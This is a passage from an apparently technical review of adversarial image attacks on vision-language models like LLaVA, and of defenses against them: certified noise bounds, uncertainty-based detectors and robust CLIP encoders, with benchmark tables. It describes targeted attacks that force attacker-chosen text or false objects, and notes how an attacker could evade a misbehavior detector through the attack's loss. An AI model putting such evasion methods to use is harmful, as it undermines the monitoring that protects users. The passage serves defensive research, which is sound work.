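where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is heavy noise, and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, or 338,688 colour values. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of 0.0157 × √338,688, or about 9.1, which is 16 times too long. The guarantee would cover an even change of about a quarter of one colour level, and attacks on video have already worked with one level.

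The proof holds only up to that limit, and the model may or may not be fooled beyond it. The formula doesn't apply to the similar-looking vote used by Akbarian and colleagues, because they add noise to the VAE's code instead of the pixels.

### Detecting the attack instead

A system could also leave the image unchanged and flag answers that look unreliable. One measurable difference is that noise moves the tokens of attacked images further than those of clean images. Islam and colleagues used this effect to detect altered map photographs.

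Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, look for trouble at the other end of the model. Just before a language model chooses a word, it has a vector of features, which a final matrix converts into a score for each possible word. Their method treats every feature as evidence for or against each output and adds the evidence up. With e⁺ as the total evidence for one output and e⁻ as the total against it, the conflict for that output on its own is

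(1 − exp(−e⁺)) · (1 − exp(−e⁻))

If the evidence for and the evidence against each total 2, the conflict is about 0.75. If the evidence against is only 0.1, the conflict falls to about 0.08. A second score, ignorance, sums exp(−e⁻) over all outputs and is high when there is little evidence against any of them. Both scores need only one run of the model and no extra training.

Huang and colleagues tested the scores on four open models and four kinds of failure, including adversarial images. They compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The relative gain in AUROC over strong existing methods was 10.4% for conflict and 7.5% for ignorance. For example, a relative gain of 10.4% would raise an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77.

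These gains don't measure how many attacks the detector misses at an acceptable number of false alarms, which is what an operator needs to know and which depends on how common attacks are. For example, if one image in a thousand has been attacked, and a detector catches 90% of attacked images but wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

A targeted hallucination could also be harder to detect than most failures. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary hallucinations are associated with high conflict. A partial replacement, where the tokens contain evidence for both the dog and the cat, might well produce high conflict too. But if the attack has replaced the dog completely, the features may look much like those of a real photograph of a cat and contain no conflicting evidence. The detector would then be most likely to miss the most successful attacks.

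Their benchmark is a fixed set of examples, so its adversarial images were presumably not designed to evade this detector. An attacker with the model's weights could try to evade it by adding the conflict score to the attack's loss, because the score comes from features whose gradients they can already compute.

### Training the encoder to resist

Replacing the encoder is a more direct test of the cause. The usual method is adversarial training, in which a program attacks each training image and the network learns to give the right output anyway. TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and others introduced, applies this to CLIP using ImageNet's labelled photographs. With φ as the image encoder, ψ(tₖ) as the text embedding for class k and y as the correct class, it minimises the worst case, over all changes within the budget, of

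−log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) ]

where z is the attacked image. This rewards the encoder for matching the attacked image to its own class name better than to the other ImageNet classes.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two drawbacks. The loss only involves ImageNet's classes, so embeddings of anything else may shift unpredictably. It also ignores the length of the image vector, while LLaVA and similar models use the vectors at their full length. Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or text. For each image x, its loss is

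L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z within ε of x

where φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. The new encoder has to give every slightly altered version of an image nearly the same embedding that the old encoder gave the clean one.

The formula limits how far an attacker can move the embedding. If the loss for an image is r², the embeddings of the clean and attacked versions are both within r of φ₀(x), so they are at most 2r apart. If r is 3 and the target photograph's embedding is 20 away, the attacker can cover less than a third of the distance. This limit is not guaranteed in practice, because the training uses ten search steps to find the worst z only approximately, and the encoder may do worse on new images.

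The loss also keeps the new encoder close to the old one on clean pictures, because the unaltered image is one of the z's. An existing LLaVA can therefore use the new encoder without retraining. The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and attacked the model with full access to its weights, including the new encoder's. The table shows the versions trained at 4/255, attacked at the same budget. CIDEr measures how closely a description matches captions written by people. F1 on POPE combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of objects present that it confirms. Higher is better for both.

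| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | COCO captions, clean (CIDEr) | COCO captions, attacked (CIDEr) | Attacker's sentence printed | POPE, clean (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 100% | 84.5 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 0% | 72.2 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 0% | 76.3 |

The targeted attack ran for 10,000 steps on 150 image-sentence pairs, so its true success rate on the FARE model is probably below 3% under these conditions. Changing the encoder alone had a large effect.

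The criterion was strict, however, because the output had to contain the attacker's exact text, such as advice to sell one's stocks. An attack could fail this test and still make the model report a false object. In one example, LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder described a picture of horses in the snow as a black horse, and the attacked version as a black dog. Untargeted attacks also still did a lot of damage, reducing FARE's caption score from 102.4 to 40.9. The most important test for targeted hallucinations would be to run a token-matching attack such as TokRA on a model with a FARE encoder and ask about the source and target objects separately.

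FARE's φ is CLIP's single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. The protection still carried over to LLaVA, presumably because the same layers produce both.

Attackers who didn't know about the new encoder did much worse. Schlarmann and colleagues optimised images against OpenFlamingo, which uses the same CLIP encoder as the ordinary LLaVA. These images cut the ordinary LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, but with the FARE encoder LLaVA scored 108.8 on them, about the same as on clean images.

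### Robust encoders in full models

FARE has to stay close to the original CLIP, which may limit how robust it can become. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* dropped this requirement and used publicly available encoders that were adversarially trained on very large sets of images and captions. It then trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them in the usual way. One of these encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as LLaVA's CLIP encoder, which makes the comparison reasonably fair.

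The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The attacks had full access to the defended model and a budget of 8/255.

| Model | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked (CIDEr) | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | POPE, clean (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% | 86.4 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% | 77.1 |
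| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 83.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the language model also trained on attacked images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 84.8 |

AdvXLCLIP-L lowers the model's scores on clean images by about four points for captioning and under three for question answering, and its caption score under attack is three times FARE's. An attacker with the weights can still cut the model's caption score by more than half at a perturbation budget of 8/255, though that is twice the budget used for most of the encoders' adversarial training.

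The study also ran targeted attacks of 10,000 steps, with three captions for each of 25 COCO images. FARE gave partial protection at 4/255 and little at 8/255, where most attacks succeeded. The models built on AdvXLCLIP-L resisted the attacks at both budgets. FARE's protection at 4/255 was weaker than the complete protection that Schlarmann and colleagues reported. This may be because the later study retrained FARE for larger images, which give the attacker more than twice as many colour values to adjust.

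The encoder's training data also mattered. An encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs did worse than FARE on nearly every average, with a clean caption score of just 54.3. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the training data determine which fragile patterns a classifier relies on. These results suggest something similar for encoders, although the two encoders also differ in size and design.

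The study's claim that its training improves grounding holds only in comparison with earlier robust encoders. The original CLIP still has the best POPE score, 86.4 against 84.8 for the study's encoder. FARE scores about nine points below CLIP in this study and about eight below it in the one by Schlarmann and colleagues. Making an encoder harder to attack has so far made ordinary hallucinations slightly or considerably more common.

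This is easier to understand if the two problems have partly different causes. An encoder that ignores faint patterns loses some of the detail that helps it recognise small or unusual objects. The language model may then rely on its priors.

### Changing the language model instead

The fact that a better encoder helps does not by itself show how much of the problem the encoder causes, because a perfectly stable encoder would stop any attack on the pixels, however easily the language model could be misled. The opposite experiment keeps the fragile encoder and tries to fix the rest of the model.

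*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* left the original CLIP encoder unchanged and trained the connector and language model on attacked images with the correct answers. On clean images, average caption scores fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the strongest attack, both scores were still about zero.

The most natural explanation is that the attack changes the tokens so much that the language model can't learn to recover the right answer from them. The model may even learn to rely less on the image, which would explain the losses on clean images. But one failed training recipe is weaker evidence than a successful one would be. The training attacks used only three search steps, and the collapse on clean images suggests that the training went wrong. A different recipe might have done better.

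Changing the wording of the prompt is a milder intervention on the language model. The study tested warnings that the image might contain, or certainly contained, adversarial changes, and also tested adding random text before the question. Rishika Bhagwatkar and others had reported in 2024 that such prompt changes help, but against a weaker attack. Against the stronger attack, they barely improved the model with the original CLIP encoder but gave some additional benefit with the robust encoders. A warning can't restore evidence that is missing from the tokens, but it might help the model make better use of the evidence that remains.

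The connector and language model make some difference once the tokens are reasonably stable. With the robust encoder, training them on attacked images raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and changed the caption score by only two points. Replacing CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L had a larger effect, raising accuracy from 0% to 25.9% and the caption score by about 40 points. These differences indicate that the encoder accounts for most of LLaVA's vulnerability to these attacks, which is consistent with the success of attacks that never use the language model in their search.

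The evidence is weaker for models whose encoders were trained much further, such as Qwen3-VL. It is also weaker for false objects than for wrong captions or fixed sentences, and it does not extend to ordinary hallucinations. The robust encoder kept the tokens of attacked images at a similarity of about 0.95 to those of clean images, but the model built on it made slightly more mistakes on POPE than the model with the original CLIP.
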